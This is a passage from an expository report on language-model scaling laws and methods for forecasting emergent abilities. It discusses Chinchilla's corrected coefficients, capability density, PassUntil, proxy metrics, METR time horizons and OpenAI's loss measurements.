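The last row uses corrected coefficients from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which recovered 240 of the original data points from a published graph and found that the formula fitted them badly. The published coefficients had been rounded too much, and the fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. They halve the gap between the two models but leave Chinchilla ahead.

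The correction matters more to whether a larger model could have made up for Gopher's shortage of text. With the published coefficients, even an infinitely large model trained on 300 billion tokens would have a slightly higher loss than Chinchilla. With the corrected ones, a model could match Chinchilla on that much text, but it would need about 2 trillion parameters.

Chinchilla also scored higher on MMLU, with 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0%, and beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 subjects. Gopher was ahead on four, including college mathematics and formal logic. The extra text may not explain all of the improvement, because Chinchilla also used a different optimizer, a slightly different tokenizer and more precise arithmetic. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a model with 680 million parameters clearly did better with the new optimizer and more precise arithmetic than with Gopher's setup.

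Developers had built models like Gopher partly on the advice of Kaplan and colleagues, who recommended using a tenfold increase in compute to train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. Kaplan and colleagues had set the learning-rate schedule for the same training length in every run, so their measurements partway through a run made shorter training look less effective than it could be. Hoffmann and colleagues matched the schedule to the length of each run and concluded that parameters and training tokens should grow at the same rate.

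This conclusion became a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter, but the best ratio varies. According to *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), models that generate text by gradually refining a whole passage need 2.2 to 6.7 times as much text as the rule suggests, and correspondingly fewer parameters. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) notes that Hoffmann and colleagues' results put the best size for Gopher's compute at 40 billion parameters on one dataset and 73 billion on another. However, those two figures come from different fitting methods, and the lower one depends on the faulty fit.

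The rule also covers only the cost of training. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, developers train small models far past this ratio because they are cheaper to run. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, which is nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter for the model with 8 billion parameters. The corrected formula predicts a loss of 2.02 for such a model, almost the same as that of Gopher, which has 35 times as many parameters. This prediction is rough because no model used to fit the formula was trained on more than about 500 billion tokens.

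### The contents of the text and the design of the network

The formula includes the number of tokens but not their content. Wei and colleagues listed 14 BIG-bench tasks on which PaLM (62 billion parameters) beat chance but GPT-3 (175 billion) and LaMDA (137 billion) did not. The tasks include understanding metaphors, solving logic puzzles and answering questions in Persian.

PaLM was trained on 780 billion tokens and GPT-3 on only 300 billion, so the amount of text could explain part of PaLM's lead over GPT-3. It is unclear whether it could also explain PaLM's lead over LaMDA, because published counts of LaMDA's training tokens differ. Hoffmann and colleagues list 168 billion. Wei and colleagues list 674 billion, and with that count the formula predicts a lower loss for LaMDA than for this PaLM model.

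Wei and colleagues suggested that PaLM benefited from better training text, with more code and more languages than LaMDA's, and from a tokenizer that splits numbers into single digits. Nobody tested these explanations separately, because retraining such large models would have cost too much. Size still mattered, since the 8-billion-parameter PaLM could not answer the Persian questions despite training on the same text. Success seems to have required both suitable text and a large enough model.

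For some architectures, even the number of parameters is ambiguous. In a dense model, every parameter helps to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many blocks of parameters, called experts, and a component called a router selects a few of them for each token. Suppose a model has 10 billion shared parameters and 64 experts with 5 billion each, and the router picks two experts per token. The model has 330 billion total parameters but only 20 billion active ones. It is nearly five times as large as a dense 70-billion-parameter model by total count, but less than a third as large by active count.

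The active count determines the arithmetic per token, so it is the N to use when estimating training compute as 6ND. The total count seems to be a better guide to how many facts a model stores. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested models on about 1,300 factual questions, many of them very obscure. Across 41 mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters explained 41%. A fact can be stored in any of the experts, including those the router rarely selects.

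### Loss as a substitute for size

More parameters and more training text both lower the loss, so the loss might predict abilities better than either. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* tested this idea on more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters. All used the same architecture, tokenizer and mixture of English and Chinese text.

"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" followed three models, with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters, through 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of training. It plotted checkpoints' scores on 12 sets of questions against their loss. Points from all three models fell on the same curve, so a small model with long training did about as well as a large model with short training when their losses were equal.

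On eight of the tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, all three models scored no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, a set of math word problems called GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of those problems. The team proposed redefining an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss.

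Under this definition, an ability has no single threshold in parameter count. The corrected formula from Besiroglu and colleagues shows how widely the size can vary. These combinations would all reach a loss of 2.2 on Hoffmann and colleagues' text:

| Parameters | Training tokens needed |
|---|---|
| 32 billion | about 40 billion |
| 6 billion | about 110 billion |
| 1.5 billion | about 1.5 trillion |

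Size still sets a limit. Below about 800 million parameters, the formula gives a loss above 2.2 however much text the model sees.

The shared threshold is also some evidence that abilities emerge together, but it is weaker than it would be if the four tests were unrelated. Two are exams, and the other two contain the same math problems in different languages. The evidence that size makes no difference to the threshold comes from only three models, because the team's 28 shorter training runs all ended with scores near chance on these tests.

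Comparing losses is much harder when models come from different developers. Loss depends on the tokenizer and on the text used to measure it, since computer code is easier to predict than poetry. Suppose two models each give the word "unbelievable" a probability of 1 in 100. A model that treats the word as a single token has a loss of 4.6 on that token, while one that splits it into three tokens has an average loss of only about 1.5 per token, although the two predictions are equally good. The team therefore suggested testing all models on the same public text and adjusting for differences in their tokenizers.

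Even when loss is measured on the same text, it may not show which models perform better on other tasks. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, measured the loss of 18 reasoning models from six families on the same sample of web pages. The ranking by loss had an average rank correlation of only 0.36 with the rankings on six difficult tests of mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. After learning to predict text, these models had gone through different kinds of further training, which can improve reasoning without making web pages easier to predict. Loss is therefore a good way to compare models only if they were trained in the same way.

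### Smaller models catching up

A parameter count also becomes less informative as training methods improve. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured this change with a quantity they called capability density:

density = effective parameters / actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the size at which a model from a fixed reference family would get the same score. If a new model with 4 billion parameters does as well as a reference model with 8 billion, its density is 2. The team estimated the effective count in four steps:

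1. They trained six sizes of reference model, from 5 million to 800 million parameters, on varying amounts of text.
2. They fitted a formula for the loss on test answers, with one term for parameters and one for training tokens.
3. They fitted an S-shaped curve that converts this loss into a test score, using larger and better-trained models because the small ones mostly scored at chance.
4. They ran the calculation backwards from a new model's score to the number of parameters that a reference model would need, assuming 1 trillion training tokens.

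The team measured the density of 29 openly available models, using five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The first Llama models, from February 2023, had densities below 0.1. By late 2024, the best small models had reached about 3. The highest density to date doubled roughly every 3.3 months, a trend the team called the densing law. *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, from Tsinghua University, describes the version published in November 2025, which covers 51 models released up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. At that rate, a model with about 6.5 billion parameters could match a 70-billion-parameter model from a year earlier.

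Some of this growth comes from training small models on more text. The reference family is fixed at 1 trillion tokens, so any model trained on more text tends to look denser. By the corrected Hoffmann formula, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens has the same loss as one with 23 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion. Extra text alone would give the smaller model a density of nearly 3. Density rose more than thirtyfold, so better text and training methods must also have contributed.

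The rise in density may come partly from training on material that resembles the tests, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. Their estimates for large models are less certain because their largest reference model has only 800 million parameters, and they extrapolate the rest of the curve. The law describes the best models at each date, and many others fall well below it. Most small models that developers made by compressing larger ones were less dense than the originals.

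The trend seems to apply much more to reasoning than to factual knowledge. Li compared models released at different dates and estimated how much their scores changed per month at a fixed parameter count:

| Test | Models | Change per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | +2.0 points |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 25 | +0.8 points |
| MMLU | 30 | +0.6 points |
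| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | +0.03 points |
| Li's factual questions | 93 | +0.09 points |

If the densing law applied to Li's questions, scores should have risen by about 1.3 points a month. Li argues that developers can find more compact ways to carry out a procedure, whereas a fact such as the year a museum opened can't be worked out from anything else and has to be stored. The scores in the first four rows may exaggerate progress because developers chose to publish them, but that would not easily explain why the science scores rose so much faster than the factual ones.

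Forecasts based on parameter count go out of date faster for some abilities than for others. An estimate of the model size needed for graduate-level science could be far too high within a year, while one for remembering obscure facts might still hold.

### Post-training and computation at answer time

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on instructions, human ratings or problems with known answers. This stage, called post-training, usually leaves the number of parameters unchanged, but it can greatly change the model size at which an ability seems to appear. In early experiments that Wei and colleagues describe, training on instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, and helped only at 68 billion or more. Another group soon got a similar benefit at 11 billion parameters with a different architecture. OpenAI then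 used human ratings to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose answers people preferred to those of much larger models.

Post-training can also lower a score without removing any knowledge. On Li's factual questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.5% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61.9%. Li attributes the drop mainly to the newer model more often declining to answer. Someone estimating size from these scores would conclude, probably wrongly, that the model had shrunk by about 80%.

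A model's score also depends on how much it writes before answering. Generating each token takes about 2N operations, where N is the parameter count. A model with 8 billion parameters that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning therefore uses about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ operations, twice as many as a model with 400 billion parameters that answers in 100 tokens. Parameter count alone doesn't show how much computation a model used on a problem.

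Turning on the reasoning mode of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion total parameters, raised its score from 16.5% to 46.4% on Li's second-hardest group of questions and by 17.3 points over all the questions. Across the open models in Li's study, a tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 points, so the reasoning mode raised the overall score by as much as a twelvefold increase in size would have.

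This was the largest gain among 30 pairs of models that Li tested with and without reasoning. The average gain was only 2.3 points, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell by 11 points, probably because it declined more questions. Large gains are hard to get on factual questions because reasoning may help a model retrieve a fact but can't supply one the model never stored. On the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, changing the reasoning setting alone more than tripled GPT-6 Astra's score.

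The leading companies seldom publish their models' parameter counts, which makes these effects harder to separate from size. Outsiders can estimate a count from a model's speed and price, but the estimate is uncertain by at least a factor of two. Li's method estimates it from how many facts the model can reproduce, and gives about 4.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5, with a 90% range of 1.5 trillion to 15.1 trillion. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a critique on LessWrong, reports that an earlier version of the study put the figure at 9.7 trillion. A graph of the newest models' abilities against their size would therefore rest mostly on guesses, and errors within a tenfold range could hide a real threshold or create a false one.

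### What size still predicts

Parameter count is much more useful for comparing models that differ in little else. Within one family, developers usually keep the architecture, training text and training method the same, and the larger model nearly always has the lower loss. It usually has better test scores too, except on tasks with inverse scaling or where the difference is small enough to come from the random seed. Li cites a study of the BLOOM family in which the logarithm of parameter count explained 98% of the variation in accuracy on rare facts. Across all 30 models with published GPQA Diamond scores, which came from many developers and several years, it explained only 52% of the variation in scores.

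However, models in the same family aren't always trained on the same amount of text. According to Wei and colleagues, the LaMDA models with 8.6 billion and 29 billion parameters were each trained on 132 billion tokens, while the largest was trained on 674 billion. A jump in performance at the largest size could come from the additional text as easily as from the additional parameters.

Size also limits how much a model can store. In controlled experiments with artificial facts, *Physics of Language Models* found that models can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. Li estimates that picking out a founding year from 500 plausible ones takes about 9 bits. A model with 1 billion parameters could therefore store at most about 220 million such dates, even if it stored nothing else and the names attached to them took up no room. Real models store far fewer, because they also use parameters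 for grammar and reasoning, and because they rarely learn a fact that appears only once or twice in the training text.

In Li's data, size explained 91% of the variation in factual scores across 93 open models from 19 developers. Part of this close fit comes from how Li selected the questions. He sorted them by difficulty using six models of increasing size and removed those that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong, which favors questions that larger models are more likely to answer correctly. But size also explained 90% of the variation in scores on SimpleQA, which other researchers had written for a different purpose. That figure covers only the ten models with published scores.

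A developer can use parameter count to make a reasonable forecast of factual recall, even across different model families. The forecast applies only to facts stored in the model's weights, since a small model with a search engine can answer questions about far more facts than it could store.

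## Methods that forecast abilities, and how well they have done

Factual recall rises steadily with model size, so forecasters can extend the trend. To forecast an ability that small models seem to lack, they need another measurement that already changes as those models grow. Researchers have tried several since 2023. Their best forecasts have been very close, but mostly for models only slightly larger than those tested, or for abilities that earlier models already had.

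### Why a flat curve doesn't locate the threshold

Test scores often follow an S-curve, which is flat at first, then steep, then flat again near a ceiling. If x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, a common formula is:

score(x) = A / (1 + e^(−k(x − x₀)))

A is the ceiling, k is the steepness, and x₀ is the threshold, where the score is halfway to the ceiling. Far below the threshold, the formula is close to:

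score(x) ≈ A·e^(k(x − x₀))

Suppose every model trained with up to 10²² operations gets all 1,000 questions on a test wrong. If k is 4 and the threshold is at 10²⁴ operations, the largest of these models should get about 0.03% right. If the threshold is at 10²⁶, it should get about 0.00001% right. A score of zero is the most likely result in both cases, so the test can't distinguish thresholds a hundredfold apart.

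Measuring very low scores accurately helps, but it doesn't settle the matter. Two curves with different ceilings can match in the flat part and then separate:

| Training compute (operations) | Score if the ceiling is 100% | Score if the ceiling is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| 10²¹ | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 10²² | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10²⁴ | 9% | 7% |
| 10²⁶ | 91% | 20% |

Even if the forecaster knows the ceiling is 100%, a small error in the steepness, k, can greatly change the predicted threshold. In this example, k is about 2.3, so a score of 0.1% at 10²² operations puts the threshold at 10²⁵. If k were a quarter lower, the same score would put it at 10²⁶.

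### Measuring very low success rates

A model that nearly always fails may still succeed once in 10,000 attempts. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, introduced a method called PassUntil to measure such rates:

1. Let the model write an answer, choosing its tokens at random according to their probabilities, and check the answer immediately.
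2. Repeat until one or two answers pass, or give up after about 100,000 attempts.
3. Divide the number of passes by the number of attempts to estimate the success rate.
4. Fit a curve to the success rates of several model sizes and extend it to a larger one.

The curve follows from assuming that the loss on every token of the correct answer falls toward zero as a power law:

success rate = exp(−c·N^(−α))

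Here c and α are constants to fit. Taking logarithms twice turns the curve into a straight line:

log(−log(success rate)) = log c − α·log N

The team trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on computer code and the other on code mixed with the Pile. They used the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast the success rate of the largest. In one version of the forecast, they fitted a single curve to the average success rate. In the other, they fitted each question separately, using the loss on the correct answer when a question was too hard for the small models to pass.

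| Task | Measured success rate | Forecast from the average | Forecast from separate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs (first series) | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| Writing programs (second series) | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Working out dates | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Naming a film from emoji | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The best forecast, which the paper's abstract reports, missed by 0.05% of the measured value. The same version missed by 19% on the emoji task. Since the measured rates are estimated from randomly sampled answers, a match as close as 0.05% must be partly luck.

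The forecasts also covered a short distance. The largest model had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and used about 2.6 times the compute. It failed 94% of the time at writing programs and more than 99% of the time on the other two tasks. The experiment shows that very low success rates can rise steadily, but none of the forecasts extended to a model large enough to do any of the three tasks well.

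PassUntil doesn't work on multiple-choice tests, where guessing gets 25% of answers right and hides any small improvement. It also needs a quick way to check up to 100,000 answers per question, which is easy when the answers are short programs and much harder when they are legal arguments.

Some abilities improve faster with model size than a straight line predicts. Hu and colleagues tested models on eight tasks that required learning a deliberately unusual pattern from examples in the prompt. On five of them, progress accelerated with size, so a line fitted to the small models would have underestimated the larger ones. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never passed in 100,000 attempts.

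A chain of reasoning steps can't explain the acceleration if each step follows the formula. The easy steps improve first, after which the slowest one holds the model back, so progress should slow down. Hu and colleagues suggest instead that a model contains several mechanisms for the same task and that the best one determines its success. Suppose one mechanism starts out better but improves slowly, while another starts out much worse and improves quickly:

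| Parameters | Success rate of the slow mechanism | Success rate of the fast mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.03% | almost 0% |
| 1 billion | 0.17% | 0.18% |
| 10 billion | 0.6% | 14% |
| 100 billion | 1.8% | 53% |

A forecaster with models of up to 1 billion parameters would see only the slow mechanism and expect a success rate of 0.6% at 10 billion, when the real figure would be 14%. A formula with two mechanisms fit the five curves better than a straight line, but it has more numbers to adjust, and Hu and colleagues call their own test of the idea superficial. If the idea is right, even precise measurements of small models can produce a badly wrong forecast.

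### Finetuning small models on the task

Finetuning means training a finished model further on examples of a particular task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues found that this makes an ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would (*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, 2024). Finetuning on more examples makes the ability appear in still weaker models.

Snell and colleagues fitted a curve relating the number of finetuning examples to the loss at which models first beat chance, then extended it to models that see only a few examples in the prompt. In a hypothetical version that uses parameter count instead of loss, finetuned models first beat chance at 2 billion parameters with 10,000 examples, at 4 billion with 1,000 and at 8 billion with 100. If the pattern continues, a model that sees only ten examples should succeed at about 16 billion parameters.

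In the best cases, the method could predict whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to about four times as much compute. That much extra compute only doubles the parameter count when developers increase parameters and training text by the same factor. Training PaLM took about eight times as much compute as training GPT-3, so the method could not have predicted PaLM's abilities from models at GPT-3's scale.

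The finetuned scores include points on both sides of a threshold, which makes the curve much easier to fit than when every score is zero. But if finetuning never lifts the small models above chance, there is no trend to extrapolate. The method also requires training examples for the task, so developers can use it only to check for abilities they already know to look for.

### Reading an expert's solution

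A mark of right or wrong reduces a long piece of reasoning to one bit of information. Patel and colleagues instead measure how well a model predicts a solution that an expert has already written. A model that can't solve a problem may still recognize the next step once it has read the earlier ones. Their method works as follows:

1. Collect worked solutions from people or from stronger models.
2. Have the candidate model read each solution and record the probabilities it gives to every possible next token.
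3. Calculate ten statistics from these probabilities, such as how often the expert's token is among the model's five most likely choices.
4. Average each statistic in eight ways, for example by giving more weight to rare tokens or to places where the model is uncertain.

This gives 80 scores, which the team calls proxy metrics. The model never has to write an answer, so they are cheap to calculate.

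A weighted combination of the proxy metrics ranked the 18 reasoning models much better than loss on web pages had. The team chose the weights using four of the six tests and then ranked the models on the other two. The average rank correlation was 0.81, more than twice the figure for loss. It would probably be somewhat lower for entirely new models, because the 18 models included the ones used to choose the weights.

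A second experiment used small models to choose training text for a larger one. Other researchers had trained models on each of 25 collections of text, and the team tried to predict which collections would produce the best model with 1 billion parameters. The best single proxy metric ranked more than 85% of pairs of collections correctly, using about one hundred-thousandth of the larger model's compute. Matching that accuracy by testing the small models directly took roughly 10,000 times as much compute. This result makes the method look slightly better than it is, because the team picked the best metric after trying all of them.

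The third experiment comes closest to forecasting an ability. It used early checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to forecast the model's accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests about 18 times further into training. The proxy forecast had an average error of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from loss and 5.5 for one from compute. Its error on MMLU was only 0.1 points, but it was the best of the three methods on only five tests. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, it was off by 6.9 points, while the compute forecast was almost exact.

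All ten of these forecasts follow one model through training. Patel and colleagues have not shown that curves from a small model also hold for a large one, and they did not forecast accuracy on difficult reasoning tests. Berti and colleagues describe an earlier approach that uses easier tasks as stand-ins for a later ability. This approach has a similar problem, because someone has to know which ability to look for before choosing those tasks.

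### From compute to loss, and from loss to accuracy

Large developers have mostly relied on the smoothness of loss. The GPT-4 report by Achiam and colleagues describes a forecast of the model's success at HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. OpenAI used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, C, and fitted:

−average of log(pass rate) = a·C^(−k)

This is close to the formula behind PassUntil, but it uses compute instead of parameter count. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and recorded its forecasts before training ended. The forecast it published as an example was very accurate, and the others were nearly as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group.

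A thousandfold extrapolation is far longer than those of Hu or Snell and colleagues. But the small models could already solve some of the problems, and the forecast excluded the hardest ones, which were most like a new ability. The same report describes how GPT-4 unexpectedly did well on Hindsight Neglect, a task on which earlier models had done worse as they grew larger.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a two-step method for forecasting accuracy on ARC Challenge. Meta first trained small models with up to 10²² operations and fitted a line relating compute to their loss on the correct answers. It then fitted an S-curve relating that loss to accuracy. The largest Llama 3 model was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly 4,000 times as many as the largest of the small models, and the forecast for it was only slightly too low.

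Meta could fit the second step because it also had scores from the older Llama 2 models, which were already good at these questions. Those scores covered the steep part of the S-curve, which the small models' scores could not. For an ability that no existing model has, there would be no such scores, so the threshold would be as uncertain as before.

The Allen Institute for AI (AI2) tested a cheaper version. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, trained a "ladder" of small models using about 1% of the compute of two targets, which had 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used these formulas:

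task loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k(task loss − L₀)))

The first equation has the same form as the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, but it predicts loss on the answers to one test. The second is an S-curve that rises as loss falls, where b is the score from guessing and L₀ is the threshold. On four multiple-choice tests, the forecasts were within 2 percentage points for both targets. On another four, the errors averaged 6.9 points, often because the scores were noisy.

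The second formula magnifies errors in the first. If a is 0.75 and k is 10, accuracy near the threshold changes by about 1.9 percentage points for every 0.01 change in loss. An error of 0.03 in the predicted loss would shift the predicted accuracy by nearly 6 points. Neither formula accounts for the wrong options, which can also change a multiple-choice score.

### Using models that other people have trained

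Training a ladder of models is expensive, but hundreds of finished models are already public. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used about 100 of them. Their method has three steps:

1. Put the models' scores on standard tests into a table and find a few weighted averages, called principal components, that capture most of the differences between models.
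2. Within each model family, fit a line relating these components to the logarithm of training compute.
3. Fit an S-curve relating the components to the score on the task of interest.

Three components captured about 97% of the variation in scores. They rose regularly with compute in every family, although some families needed less compute than others to reach the same scores. Ruan and colleagues fitted curves to weaker models and could then predict the scores of stronger ones on several tasks that earlier work had called emergent. They also predicted how GPT-4 would do on tasks that require a series of actions, using its results on simpler tests.

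Using many model families fills the gaps between model sizes that can make a gradual rise look like a jump, but the third step still requires some models that have begun to succeed at the task.

The method also assumes that the relationship between tests stays the same. Suppose competition mathematics has always improved along with general knowledge, and developers then begin training models specifically on mathematics. Mathematics scores could rise quickly while the general components barely change, and the old curve would then underestimate them. Most forecasts in this study concern models that already existed, which makes them weaker evidence than forecasts recorded before anyone had trained the target model.

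### Tests across many tasks

A method can look reliable if researchers try it mainly on tasks that scale smoothly. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked 46 tasks using results from an earlier study. Only 18 (39%) improved in the regular way that the usual formulas require. On the others, scores got worse, jumped, moved up and down, or showed no clear trend.

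The figure depends on the models as well as the tasks. The models had fewer than 7 billion parameters, so some tasks with no trend were probably too hard for all of them. The result doesn't show that 61% of abilities are unpredictable, but a developer can't assume that a formula that worked on one test will work on the next. Lourie, Hu and Cho also found that the trend for a single task could change with apparently minor choices, such as which text they used to measure loss.

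Owen (2024), in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, extrapolated benchmark scores across a tenfold increase in compute. His forecasts of the average score on BIG-Bench Hard were off by about 6 percentage points. Forecasts for individual BIG-bench tasks were off by about 18 points, but were still better than guessing.

Average scores are easier to predict than scores on single tasks because a higher-than-expected score on one task can offset a lower-than-expected score on another. If the forecasts for BIG-Bench Hard's 23 tasks each had an independent error of about 18 points, the error in their average would be only about 4 points. The actual error in the average was higher, so some of the task errors probably had a common cause, such as one model family having better training text. With an error of 18 points on a single task, a forecast can miss a new ability or predict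 one that doesn't appear.

The first step of a two-step forecast, predicting loss, can also fail. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted loss formulas to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested how well the formulas predicted the loss of models with up to 268 million. Success depended mainly on hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, such as the size of each adjustment to the weights.

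With 4 combinations of settings per size, the small models showed no scaling law. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models were much more sensitive to their settings than large ones. Among randomly chosen settings, 7.9% came close to the best possible loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Many earlier failures to extrapolate from small models may therefore have come from poor settings. Trying hundreds of settings is practical at this scale, since one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as about 65,000 runs with 4 million.

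Long extrapolations were unreliable even with good settings. When the team fitted the same formula to separate samples of 128 runs, the curves agreed near the data but spread apart at larger sizes. This happened mainly because the irreducible loss is hard to estimate from small models, whose losses are still far above it.

This uncertainty can reverse the choice between two model designs. The team compared two transformer designs that differ in where they place a normalization layer. One was better at every size tested, but the fitted curves implied that the other would eventually overtake it if each design had its own irreducible loss, and never would if both had the same one. The team could not tell from the small models which assumption was right.

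Lourie and colleagues therefore recommend using small models to understand how a design behaves instead of simply extending a curve. They also rely on evidence that models trained on the same text have equal abilities when their loss is equal. Developers can use this evidence to choose the design with the lower loss, but not to predict what a model with that loss will be able to do.

### Forecasts over calendar time

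Many of the best-known forecasts of AI ability don't use model size or loss. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, where length is the time a human expert takes, not the time the model takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR tests the model on tasks of many lengths and fits an S-curve to the results. Models usually succeed at the short tasks and fail at the long ones, so the curve has data on both sides of the 50% point.

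*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon on METR's mostly software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 it had reached up to 27 hours for public models on a newer and harder set of tasks.

Earlier data gave a slower forecast. According to METR (2026), its original tasks showed a doubling every 7 months from 2019 to 2025. Extending that trend from one hour in March 2025 gives about 7 hours by November 2026, roughly a quarter of the figure METR reported. The comparison is rough because the tasks have changed, but growth was exponential, as forecast, and much faster than expected.

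The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but plausible errors could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every human time were twice as long, every horizon would double and the doubling time would stay the same. An error that grows with task length would be more serious because it would also change the doubling time. METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January 2026 set and estimated the rest.

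The same time horizon can reflect very different sets of abilities. A model that succeeds at half of the eight-hour tasks might have a 50% chance on each one, or it might always succeed at fixing software and always fail at designing experiments. If its successor succeeds at 70% of them, the added successes could come from either kind of work. The horizon would rise in much the same way, and the earlier trend would not have shown which kind of work would improve. Tasks that METR never included don't affect the horizon.

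Horizons differ greatly between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared software with mathematics, science questions, self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. Models at that time had horizons of an hour or more on many reasoning and coding tests, but only about two minutes on operating a computer through its screen. Doubling times also ranged from 2.5 to 17 months, so a forecast of when a model would manage a one-hour programming task would have been little help in predicting when it could fill in an online form.

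The same unevenness appears within a single company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its coding agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. In a breakdown by task type, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

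These figures also suggest a much shorter horizon than METR's, since agents still failed at slightly more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work is messier than test tasks, and that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate what models can do in practice. OpenAI's results aren't directly comparable with METR's, because OpenAI estimated the human times and used its own projects. Still, METR's tasks mostly have answers that a program can check, so a forecast based on them may not carry over to work without clear answers.

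### OpenAI's loss measurements

OpenAI has also published an unusually direct record of loss and abilities. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the loss of several models on the company's internal code, before any post-training:

| Loss on OpenAI's code | Ability that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
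| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | Useful chain-of-thought reasoning |
| below 0.8 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |

The model with a loss of 0.91 could reason usefully in writing, and the one with a loss of 0.76, only about 16% lower, solved problems mathematicians had worked on for years. Pachocki writes that nobody could clearly tell beforehand that these abilities would appear at these values. OpenAI had forecast GPT-4's loss on the company's own code very accurately, so the missing information was how loss relates to ability.

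The table can't establish that link, because it pairs each ability with a loss only after the fact, and many other things changed between models. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. Most of the large improvement over that period must have come from post-training and longer reasoning. Pachocki himself notes that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering this loss. A change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o may also have affected the numbers.

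Microsoft has since reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, measured on the same code with the same tokenizer. This is close to the loss of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. If researchers gave both models the same post-training and tested them on many tasks, they could see whether models with equal loss have equal abilities even when two companies train them on different text. Neither company has published such a comparison.

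Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He doesn't know what they will be and says that OpenAI may not be testing for them.
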